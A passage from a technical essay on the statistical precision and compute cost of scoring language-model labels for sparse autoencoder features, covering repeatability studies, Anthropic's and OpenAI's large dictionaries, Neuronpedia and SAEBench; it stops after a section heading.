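At 80% accuracy on both groups, the standard error of the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.0032 + 0.0032} = 0.04$ with 50 contexts of each kind, and 0.09 with ten of each. A feature with a true score of 0.80 will therefore usually score between 0.72 and 0.88 on 100 contexts, but between about 0.62 and 0.98 on 20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many contexts.

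The number of contexts used to score each feature varies widely between papers. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for labels, used 50 activating and 50 random contexts for detection and again for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each in their main experiments. *C²R* (2026), which tests a change to SAE training, used 15 contexts per feature, which gives a standard error of about 0.10 at 80% accuracy.

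A test doesn't need equal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts. If a scorer gets 62% of activating contexts right and 98% of non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.80, and nearly all of the standard error comes from the activating contexts. EleutherAI's 2024 test, with 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts, would then have a standard error of 0.038, compared with 0.036 for 50 of each. But using fewer non-activating contexts makes it harder to catch labels that are too broad.

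The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to contexts in the same prompt may be correlated, since one misreading of the label can affect all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage. On one reading test, accounting for the correlation made the standard error three times as large. If a prompt contains five contexts and their answers correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$, and the error of 0.04 becomes 0.047.

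Money is better spent on scoring new contexts than on asking the scorer about the same ones again. Repeating the questions reduces only the randomness in the scorer's answers, whereas new contexts also reduce the error from the choice of contexts. In an example Miller works through, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half at the same cost. Reading the probability of "yes" instead of sampling an answer removes the scorer's randomness at no extra cost. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) to reduce this randomness, because that can make the score less accurate.

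### The error in a dictionary's average

Most comparisons between dictionaries use an average over a random sample of features. If true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across features, the average over $F$ sampled features has an error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}{F}}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and 1,000 features, the standard error of the average score is 0.0034 for 100 contexts per feature and 0.0042 for 20. Using a fifth of the contexts adds little error to the average because the errors of individual features mostly cancel out.

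A sample of this size is enough to compare dictionaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to two separate sets of features, requires

$$F = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\,(\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2)}{\delta^2}$$

features from each dictionary. Paulo and colleagues found a fuzzing gap of 0.03 between their two dictionary sizes for Gemma 2 9B. Detecting a gap like that takes about 200 features per dictionary if $\tau$ is 0.1. Their detection scores varied more widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and at that spread it takes about 460.

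*C²R* is an example of an evaluation below these numbers. It reports that its new training method did not significantly affect interpretability, based on 128 features per SAE. With 15 contexts per feature and the same assumptions, the difference between two averages has an error of about 0.018, so the test would often miss a true difference smaller than 0.05. The paper also reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 scores. If both models judged the same 15 contexts, these correlations do not show how much the scores would change with new ones.

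Researchers can't use the same sample to rank individual features. Features outside it have no score, and adding more features doesn't reduce the error in each score, which is 0.04 with 100 contexts and 0.09 with 20. With 100 contexts, a feature with a true score of 0.80 will score higher than one with a true score of 0.85 about 18% of the time. With 20 contexts, this happens about a third of the time.

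### The ETH Zürich study

These errors come only from the choice of contexts. At ETH Zürich, van der Ben and colleagues measured how far scores move when other parts of the process change too. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They varied four things separately:

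- the text corpus, with four choices: the Pile (the collection on which the SAEs were trained), the general web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code
- the draw, with five random selections of ten contexts from each feature's 100 strongest, each followed by a new label and new scores
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label

The computed scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity, a score from Puri and colleagues, measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on texts that express the label.

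Their main measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means every repetition gives each feature the same score, and 0 means the differences between features are all noise. The study follows the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell below gives the Pythia value, then the Apertus value.

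| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was the least stable. But for repeated draws, the cheapest kind of repetition, fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores, though it was still below 0.5.

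The table also shows that the contexts affected the scores more than the label did. When the researchers reworded a label and scored it on the same contexts, the detection and simulation scores hardly changed. When they drew new contexts, the scores were far less repeatable, even if the label stayed almost the same. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced a label about algebraic equations, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

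### Why redrawing the contexts had such a large effect

According to the study's appendix, detection used the ten strongest activating contexts and ten random ones, and the researchers chose ten partly to limit computing costs. By the earlier formula, 20 contexts should give an ICC of about 0.56 if accuracy is 80% and its standard deviation across features is 0.1. The measured ICCs were much lower because the features differed less. In the repeated-draw test, the average detection score was about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 across features. At that average, the sampling error on ten contexts of each kind is at least 0.065, as large as the whole spread across features.

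More contexts would probably have made the scores more repeatable. If the choice of contexts caused all the noise, scoring on 100 contexts instead of 20 would raise detection's ICC from 0.18 to about 0.52 on Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.28 on Apertus. The values in the table therefore apply to scoring with few contexts, and a study with 50 contexts of each kind would get different ones.

The average simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although independent sampling errors over 239 features should move the average by only about 0.02. For Apertus, the average ranged from −0.13 to 0.46 and the draws fell in the same order as for Pythia, which is unlikely if the errors were independent. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of strong contexts. Scoring more features wouldn't remove a shift that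 affects all of them.

It is also odd that the researchers describe simulation as predicting a value for every token, when the prompt in the appendix asks for one number per text. If the software used that prompt, each correlation had only a few data points, which would make simulation look less repeatable than it is with OpenAI's method.

### Pipeline choices and dictionary architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs and estimated each source's share of the variance. Design's share was 0% to 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. Corpus and draw together accounted for 59% to 88% in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. In the eighth, fuzzing on Apertus, wording alone accounted for 57%. The researchers conclude that differences between published scores may reflect the process more than the dictionaries.

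A researcher can't tell from the shares whether two averages can be compared, because noise in single features mostly cancels out in an average. On Pythia, the three designs had average detection scores between 0.657 and 0.678. The average ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 across five draws for a single design, and from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. The average scores varied less between designs than between corpora.

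On Apertus, one dictionary design averaged 0.70 in detection and the other two averaged 0.62. That difference may not be real, because the dictionary with the 0.70 average scored only 0.60 on average in the repeated-draw test on the same corpus. The two tests covered different features, and many Apertus features had fewer than ten activating contexts in the sample, so the rule for which features to include may explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.60. A fair comparison of dictionaries uses the same corpus, inclusion rule, explainer and scorer for each.

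Training adds another source of variation that repeated scoring can't detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of one SAE design, each trained from several random starting points. On a test of how well a single feature detects a given concept, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the starting point for 71%. That test uses no labels, so label scores may behave differently. Still, when only one SAE is trained per design, comparing average scores can't separate the effect of the design from chance variation in training.

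### Repeatability and agreement with people

Fuzzing can be unreliable and still agree with the human ratings more closely than any other score does, because agreement and repeatability are different properties. Paulo and colleagues measured agreement, meaning whether labels that people rate highly also get high scores. Van der Ben and colleagues measured repeatability, meaning whether a feature gets the same score twice, which can happen even if the score measures the wrong thing.

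Noise limits how well a score can agree with any other measure. If the errors in two measures are independent, their correlation can't exceed the square root of either one's reliability. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human ratings therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.48. Because the sample was only 81 labels, the true reliability could be as low as 0.30, which is no higher than the ETH Zürich value for repeated draws on Pythia.

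The two versions of fuzzing also differed. The average fuzzing score in the ETH Zürich study was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, whereas Llama 70B's median in the 2025 paper was 0.76. If every feature scores close to 0.5, there is almost no real variation between features, and the ICC will be low however good the method is. The prompts printed in the ETH Zürich appendix include no worked examples, unlike the 2025 prompts. The study shows that fuzzing can fail badly in a particular setup, so researchers who use it should check that their own scorer does clearly better than chance.

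### What a stability check costs

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with several independent draws before interpreting a difference in scores. In their check, the ICC across draws should be at least 0.5, and the highest-scoring features of each draw should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

The overlap threshold is lenient, because with 250 features, two top-ten lists that overlap twice as much as expected by chance share fewer than one feature on average. In the repeated-draw test on Pythia, detection passed the threshold with an overlap of 2.1 times chance, although its top ten from one draw shared almost no features with its top ten from another.

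The study's appendix reports calls and hours but no dollar cost. The Pythia experiments took 23,665 calls and 23.7 hours, and the Apertus experiments took 22,650 calls and 27.4 hours. The repeated-draw test used five calls per feature and draw, one for the label and one for each score, so all 20 detection contexts must have shared a prompt. If the average call had 2,000 input tokens, the whole study would have cost about $30 at the Llama 70B price in the 2025 paper.

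Five detection scores for each of 250 features, on 100 contexts each, cost about $7 at that price, plus the cost of new labels. Any project that scores a whole dictionary can afford this.

### Splitting a budget for a dictionary average

A researcher with a fixed budget can score many features on few contexts or few features on many. If a label takes $L$ input tokens to write and each scoring context takes $c$, scoring $F$ features on $N$ contexts costs $F(L + cN)$ tokens. With equal numbers of each kind of context and accuracy $p$ on both, the error in the average is smallest at

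$$N^* = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{L}{c}}$$

The published detection counts give $c = 170$ with five contexts per prompt. Writing a label from 40 contexts takes perhaps 2,000 tokens, including the instructions. For $p = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the best number of contexts per feature is then about 14. The table shows the options for 20 million input tokens, which cost $6.80 at $0.34 per million. The last column gives the expected ICC if sampling contexts is the only source of noise.

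| Contexts per feature | Features | Error in the average | Error in one feature | Expected ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,405 | 0.0022 | 0.126 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 3,704 | 0.0022 | 0.089 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 1,905 | 0.0026 | 0.057 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1,053 | 0.0033 | 0.040 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 556 | 0.0044 | 0.028 | 0.93 |

For the same money, scoring 20 contexts per feature gives an average a third more precise than scoring 100. If the labels already exist, $L$ is zero and even fewer contexts are best, down to a single prompt containing both kinds of context.

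Beyond a few thousand features, extra precision is of little use. Changing the corpus moved the Pythia detection average by up to 0.033, which is fifteen times the error in the table's best rows. The money is better spent repeating the comparison with another draw or corpus.

### Splitting a budget for a per-feature filter

A filter has to keep or reject the label of every feature, so the number of features is fixed and only the number of contexts can vary. The next table shows how often the filter makes a mistake if a label needs a score of at least 0.70. The costs are for detection with Llama 70B on a dictionary of 131,000 features, without caching.

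| Contexts per feature | True score 0.80, rejected | True score 0.60, kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7% | 25% | $154 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2.5% | $770 |
| 20, then 80 more for unclear cases | under 1% | about 4% at most | about $500 |

In the last row, the software accepts labels that score 0.85 or more on the first 20 contexts, rejects those that score 0.50 or less, and scores the rest on 80 more. If true scores average 0.80 and vary by 0.1, about 55% of features need the extra contexts, and this costs about a third less than scoring every label on 100 contexts.

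A feature near the top of a noisy list probably got there partly by luck. With the same distribution of true scores, a feature that scores 0.95 on 20 contexts has an expected true score of about 0.88. If it scores 0.95 on 100 contexts, its expected true score is 0.93. Choosing the best features therefore requires scoring the finalists again on contexts that weren't used to select them. For 1,000 finalists and 200 new contexts each, this costs about $12 with Llama 70B.

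## Anthropic's and OpenAI's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A dictionary of 131,000 features is small compared with those Anthropic and OpenAI built in 2024. Anthropic's largest, for Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million features, and OpenAI's largest, for GPT-4, has 16 million. Neither company's paper reports a score for every feature. Anthropic scored small samples with a language model, and OpenAI used word patterns that software can check without a language model.

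### Anthropic's samples

Anthropic started with a one-layer transformer, on which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the SAE found more than 4,000 features in 512 neurons. For features that matched an easily identified set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, software could calculate how likely tokens in the set were, compared with all other tokens, when the feature was active. The researchers also had a language model write labels, which they scored by simulation.

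Cost doesn't prevent scoring every feature in a set of 4,000. At the prices in EleutherAI's 2025 paper, detection on 100 contexts per feature costs $24 with Llama 70B, and written-out simulation costs about $8,800 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live features.

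Anthropic used simulation to compare 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote the labels and predicted activations from them, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Samples of 100 are large enough for this comparison. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across features, two samples of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1.

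For a second score, Claude 3 Opus rated how well a feature's description fitted the text on which the feature was active:

- 0: the feature has nothing to do with the context.
- 1: the feature is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- 2: the feature is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it.
- 3: the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

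The researchers collected about 1,000 ratings for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. They chose these features because they were easy to describe, and said the four did not represent the whole dictionary. Contexts with strong activations fitted the descriptions well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened. The researchers also applied the scale to random features and neurons, and the features again did better.

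### What the ratings leave out

Templeton and colleagues call this measure specificity because it tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. As a test of the label, it measures recall, because it covers only text on which the feature is active. A label that is too broad, such as "the word 'stop'", can therefore still get a 3.

Measuring precision would require the opposite test, starting from text that fits the label and checking whether the feature is active there. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to do rigorously at scale, which they attribute to the difficulty of generating text about a concept without bias, not to cost. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every language.

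*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest activations. It argues that most of the text on which the bridge feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues accept that the name fits weak activations less well, but they consider very weak ones not especially meaningful and point out that strong activations affect the model most. Both positions are compatible with the ratings, because a label can describe a feature's important activations and still fail on most of the text where the feature is active.

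### Labels without published scores

Anthropic also used labels to find features. To check whether the dictionary covered a concept, the researchers ran a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether the label named the concept. This approach needs labels only for the five features taken from each prompt.

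The paper doesn't give the total number of labelled features. Its appendix lists about 90 features that may matter for safety, on subjects such as biological weapons and deception. Their descriptions were written mostly by Claude and have no scores. A reader commenting on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a blog post about the research, wrote that Anthropic's online catalogue shows 1,000 random features from each dictionary.

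Outside readers are most likely to rely on these 90 labels, and an average over a random sample doesn't show whether any of them is right. Scoring them by detection on 100 contexts each would cost about 53 cents with Llama 70B or $5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic's researchers tested some labels by steering. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They present such cases as examples and don't turn them into scores. The strength needed for an interesting effect varied by feature, so scoring millions of features this way would require a separate search for the right strength for each one, as intervention scoring does.

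### Why OpenAI wanted to measure precision

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens of text, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead. Most of their quality measures need no labels. One is how GPT-4's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. With the largest dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

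"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also examines whether features have simple explanations, and argues that OpenAI's 2023 simulation score depends too much on recall. For example, the broad label "stop" gets a high score for the "don't stop" feature.

They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow, because features become rarer and more specific. In Anthropic's results, for example, one San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. If each of the eleven covered an equal share of the text about the city, the label "San Francisco" would have 100% recall but only 9% precision for each of them.

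Random contexts seldom reveal this. Suppose that one context in 1,000 contains the word "stop" and one in 10,000 activates the feature. The feature is then inactive in nine of ten contexts that fit the label, but a detection test with 50 random contexts has a 95% chance of including none of those nine. It takes about 3,000 random contexts to have a 95% chance of including even one. At the 2025 prices, judging 3,000 contexts with Llama 70B costs about 18 cents per feature, or $2.6 million for the live features in OpenAI's dictionary.

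Gao and colleagues used word patterns instead of simulation with GPT-4 because simulation would have cost far more. They modified an existing method called Neuron to Graph (N2G).

### How Neuron to Graph works

N2G describes a feature by a collection of short token patterns, some with wildcards. The software builds them from up to 16 randomly chosen activations:

1. It takes the text that leads up to each activation and finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half the original strength or more.
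2. It replaces each token in that ending with a meaningless padding token. If the feature stays active, the position becomes a wildcard.
3. It inserts a padding token at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on the pattern's position in the text.
4. It combines the patterns from all the activations into one structure that stores shared parts only once.

Suppose one text for the "stop" feature ends in "please don't stop". The word "stop" alone doesn't activate the feature but "don't stop" does, so "don't stop" becomes a pattern. Another text ends in "don't ever stop", and the feature stays active when padding replaces "ever", so the second pattern is "don't", any token, "stop".

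Software can then score the patterns by searching text for them and looking up the feature's activations:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{activations that a pattern predicts}}{\text{all activations tested}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{pattern matches where the feature is active}}{\text{all pattern matches}}$$

Gao and colleagues used another 16 random activations to compute recall. Searching for matches finds the text where a false prediction could occur, so measuring precision no longer depends on finding such text by chance among random contexts. The search does not use a language model, although the subject model has to run on the shortened texts in steps 1 to 3.

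"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" gives no token count for N2G. As a rough estimate, if software starts with the last token and adds one token at a time, a four-token pattern takes about 31 tokens of processing, or 500 tokens per feature for 16 activations. For 16 million features, that is 8 billion tokens, a fifth of the text that OpenAI used to train the dictionary. Detection takes 17,000 tokens per feature. N2G's advantage shrinks on longer patterns, since a 20-token pattern would require about 10,000 tokens per feature.

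### What the patterns captured

The N2G results in the main text are for GPT-2 small, not GPT-4. The quality of the patterns varies widely between two examples in the paper. For a feature active on text about pranks and puns, precision was 0.97 and recall 0.56. For a feature active in strings of digits such as dates and times, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05.

Building patterns from only 16 activations is likely to give high precision but modest recall. If 5% of the "stop" feature's activations come from "can't stop", there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 contains it, and the patterns will miss that phrase. The recall estimate for a single feature is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.12 for a value of 0.56 measured on 16 activations.

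On average, patterns for TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for an older SAE design. Their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the older design's.

Gao and colleagues also used the patterns to score a whole dictionary at once. They replaced each feature's true activation $a$ with the value $s$ predicted by its patterns, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from these values, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Before that, they multiplied each feature's predictions by the constant $c$ that makes the average squared error $\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2]$ as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

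$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

This test penalises both missed and false activations, and it gives more weight to errors on frequently active features. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features per token did better. Running the same test with English labels would require a simulated value for every feature on every token. For a dictionary of 131,000 features and only 10,000 tokens of text, all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B would cost about $15,000.

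N2G's main weakness is that it can capture only very simple patterns, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-4 they found features that are active on one concept in several languages, or on technical subjects such as algebraic rings. A list of token patterns describes either kind of feature poorly. N2G therefore made it practical to measure precision for simple features, but GPT-4's complex features still lacked a score that was expressive and took little compute.

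### The price of scoring every feature

The table applies the 2025 prices for detection on 100 contexts, without caching. Dead features need no score because they have no activating contexts.

| Features scored | Number | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary | 33.6 million | $197,000 | $1.85 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, live features only | 12 million | $71,000 | $660,000 |
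| GPT-4, largest dictionary | 16 million | $94,000 | $880,000 |
| GPT-4, live features only | 14.9 million | $87,000 | $820,000 |
| Random sample from either | 1,000 | $6 | $55 |

Scoring a sample of 1,000 features gives a precise average score for a few dollars. Scoring all 12 million live features for Claude 3 Sonnet costs 12,000 times as much and is worthwhile only if somebody will use the individual scores.

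These totals exclude the cost of running the subject model on text to find activating contexts. A feature that is active once in 10 million tokens counts as live, but collecting 50 activating contexts for it would take about 500 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost $1,500, spread across all features.

### Stated reasons and likely reasons

OpenAI's researchers say they chose N2G for its efficiency. They hope for more expressive explanations whose precision can still be measured without too much compute.

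Anthropic's researchers give no price for scoring and don't cite cost as the reason for scoring only 100 features by simulation. They warn instead about the computing power needed to train dictionaries, and estimate that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model itself. They list the number of features as a separate problem, and suggest that automated interpretability may help with it, as may methods that use larger-scale structure among the features.

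Cost could still have been a factor, because simulation was the standard method when both papers appeared. For 12 million features, all-at-once simulation would cost $3.8 million at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, and writing out every activation would cost $26 million. Anthropic could have used the cheaper all-at-once method, because it runs its own models and can read log probabilities for the prompt. It would also pay for computing time instead of list prices, so both figures are upper estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus would have cost more.

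Detection, which EleutherAI published in July 2024, reduces the cost from $3.8 million to $71,000 with Llama 70B. Since then, cost alone doesn't explain well why a company that can afford to train a dictionary of this size would leave most of its features unscored.

In May 2026, Templeton and colleagues reposted their study as a preprint. It contains the same scoring experiments as the 2024 version, and its abstract still lists the lack of rigorous methods for evaluating features among the main limitations.

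## Gemma Scope and the labels on Neuronpedia

Anthropic and OpenAI built their large dictionaries for their own research. Open releases serve outside researchers, who often first see a feature as a short label on a web page. They need a score more than the dictionary's builders do, because the label is often the only information they have about the feature.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Llama Scope, released later that year, has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Half have about 33,000 features each and half have about 131,000, for a total of roughly 21 million. In late 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia displays features from Gemma Scope and other dictionaries beside their labels, and EleutherAI worked with Neuronpedia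 to release labels for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why labels come before scores

With Llama 70B at the 2025 prices, scoring a label by detection on 100 contexts costs 13 to 29 times as much as writing it, depending on which of the two estimates for labels is right. Labeling the 5.5 million features in a full set of 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B would cost $1,100 to $2,400, and scoring the labels would cost about $32,000. A group with $5,000 could label every feature and score about a tenth of the labels.

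Scoring all 30 million features in Gemma Scope by detection would cost about $176,000. Simulation was still the usual method in July 2024, and even the all-at-once version with Llama 70B would have cost about $1.1 million. Cost alone could explain why Gemma Scope was released without a score for every feature, although these figures don't prove that it was the reason.

Paulo and colleagues scored about 500 features in their main experiments on how to write labels. That sample is enough to compare two explainer prompts, but it is about one in 11,000 of the features in the Gemma 2 9B set.

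### How many features have a score

The table compares SAE features with two sets of neurons whose publishers scored every label. The last row covers *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which tested several public collections.

| Collection | Units | Scored | Kind of score | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons (OpenAI, 2023) | 307,200 | All | Simulation | GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons (Transluce, 2024) | 458,752 | All, in both directions | Simulation | Trained Llama 8B |
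| Gemma 2 9B features (EleutherAI's 2025 paper) | 5.5 million | About 500 in the main tests | Detection and fuzzing | Llama 70B |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, on Neuronpedia | 24,576 | Runs at scale | Fuzzing | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 70B |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, on Neuronpedia | First 1,200 checked | 12 | Fuzzing | Language models |
| Three public SAE collections and 162 new SAEs (2026) | More than 18 million | About 28,000 | Ranking by strength | Mistral 7B |

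OpenAI and Transluce both scored labels as part of producing them. Transluce had to score each of 25 candidate labels to choose among them, so publishing the winning scores added no cost. The usual procedure for SAE features is to generate one label without scoring it, which makes scoring a separate expense.

Many scores for public features exist only in research papers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for 12,160 features and neurons, and Li and colleagues ran Neuronpedia's labels for 1,550 features through a trained simulator. Someone viewing one of those features on Neuronpedia would need to know about the paper to find its result. The scores also come from different tests, so they could not be combined into a usable ranking.

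### The runs stored on Neuronpedia

Chen looked for stored scoring runs on Neuronpedia in September 2026 and found only one SAE with runs at scale. It covers the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Of the 1,001 runs Chen examined, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 500 in February 2025, Llama 3.1 70B produced 500 in March 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one.

In the Gemma 2 2B dictionary, by contrast, 12 of the first 1,200 features (1%) had a stored run. If that share held throughout a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 160 would have a score. The 12 features had 27 runs in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

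Judging by the dates, scores seem to reach the site in two ways. One run per feature from one scorer, all in the same month, looks like a batch job for a whole dictionary. A couple of runs on scattered features over eight months look like individual requests. If they are, the scored features are the ones that somebody found interesting or doubted, so their average score is a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary.

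A feature can have several labels. Chen found 105 labels for 49 of the GPT-2 features: 43 features had two, five had three and one had four. Each stored score belongs to a particular label, so a feature can have both a scored label and an unscored one. Chen scored all 105 labels with Jev on two sets of contexts, Neuronpedia's own and new excerpts of web text. The same label scored best on both sets for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about half expected by chance.

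On the 500 random features, the stored runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and those by Llama 70B averaged 0.812. A visitor who compared a Gemini score for one feature with a Llama score for another could mistake the 0.05 gap between scorers for a difference between the labels.

Chen recomputed each stored score from the individual answers and got a different result from the one Neuronpedia displays on 112 of the 1,001 runs. The averages were close, at 0.838 recomputed and 0.845 displayed. Neuronpedia also doesn't store which tokens were marked in each context. An outsider needs this to check an old run in full, and saving a few token positions per context would add almost nothing to the cost.

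### What it would cost to fill the gaps

A typical GPT-2 run has 25 contexts, a quarter of the number in the 2025 cost table. At the table's prices, fuzzing all 24,576 features of the GPT-2 dictionary once with Llama 70B would therefore cost about $42. The Gemma runs use contexts of 127 tokens instead of 17. Even if that made every prompt four times as long as in the table, fuzzing 16,384 features on 25 contexts each would cost only about $110.

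Scoring either of these dictionaries is cheap, so cost can't explain why only one of them has scores at scale. Cost would better explain a lack of scores for a whole family of dictionaries. Running detection with Llama 70B on 100 contexts for each of the 425,984 features in a set of dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B would cost about $2,500, compared with the $32 that Chen projects for Jev on a smaller sample of text. A laboratory could afford $2,500, but it is a lot for a volunteer.

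A newer scorer would not help with a label that has no suitable contexts to test it on. Van der Ben and colleagues looked for active features in 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from the Pile. Of the 300 features they sampled from the Pythia dictionary, 258 had at least one activating text, but only 143 had ten. The Apertus dictionary is four times as large, and they had to sample 2,000 of its features. Only 244 of those passed the activation threshold on at least one text, and 130 did so on ten.

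That sample had only 320,000 tokens and the Apertus threshold was strict, so a dictionary's publisher would score a larger share of features by using more text. But the example shows that this share depends on how much text the subject model processes, as well as on the price of the scorer. The choice of corpus also matters, because features missing from one may be common in another. On Wikipedia, the number of Pythia features with at least one activating text fell from 258 to 215.

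### SAEBench and the case for sampling

SAEBench, published in 2025, is a benchmark for comparing SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes eight measures in four groups: how well an SAE reconstructs activations, whether it detects known concepts, whether its features are interpretable, and whether it separates concepts from one another. For the one measure that scores labels, SAEBench uses detection on a sample of each dictionary's features, with a small commercial model as the scorer.

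The collection contains 252 SAEs, one for each combination of seven designs, three dictionary sizes, two subject models and six levels of sparsity. The dictionaries have 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 features, about 7.2 million in total. Scoring every feature by detection on 100 contexts would cost roughly $42,500 with Llama 70B. Scoring a sample of 1,000 features from each SAE would cost about $1,500, and a benchmark that needs only an average for each SAE would gain very little from scoring the rest.

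SAEBench uses even fewer contexts. Chen rebuilt its scoring windows for 50 features and obtained 200 that activate the feature, or four each. Every window has 21 tokens. If a scorer gets 80% of activating windows right, its accuracy on four of them has a standard error of 0.20, so the result for a single feature is close to useless. Over 1,000 features, however, this adds an error of less than 0.01 to the average.

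Those scores would therefore be of little help on a site like Neuronpedia, even if somebody copied them over. Visitors would have no reason to suspect that the score beside a label is based on four activating contexts. Most features would also have no score, because they were not in the sample.

SAEBench's choice of detection may have had a benefit besides low cost, although this became clear only in Chen's later work. SAEBench's software centres the window on the strongest activation, and the peak was on the middle token in 180 of the 200 windows. The rules that exploit this regularity in fuzzing don't apply to detection, which doesn't mark tokens.

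### A sample of 28,000 features on local hardware

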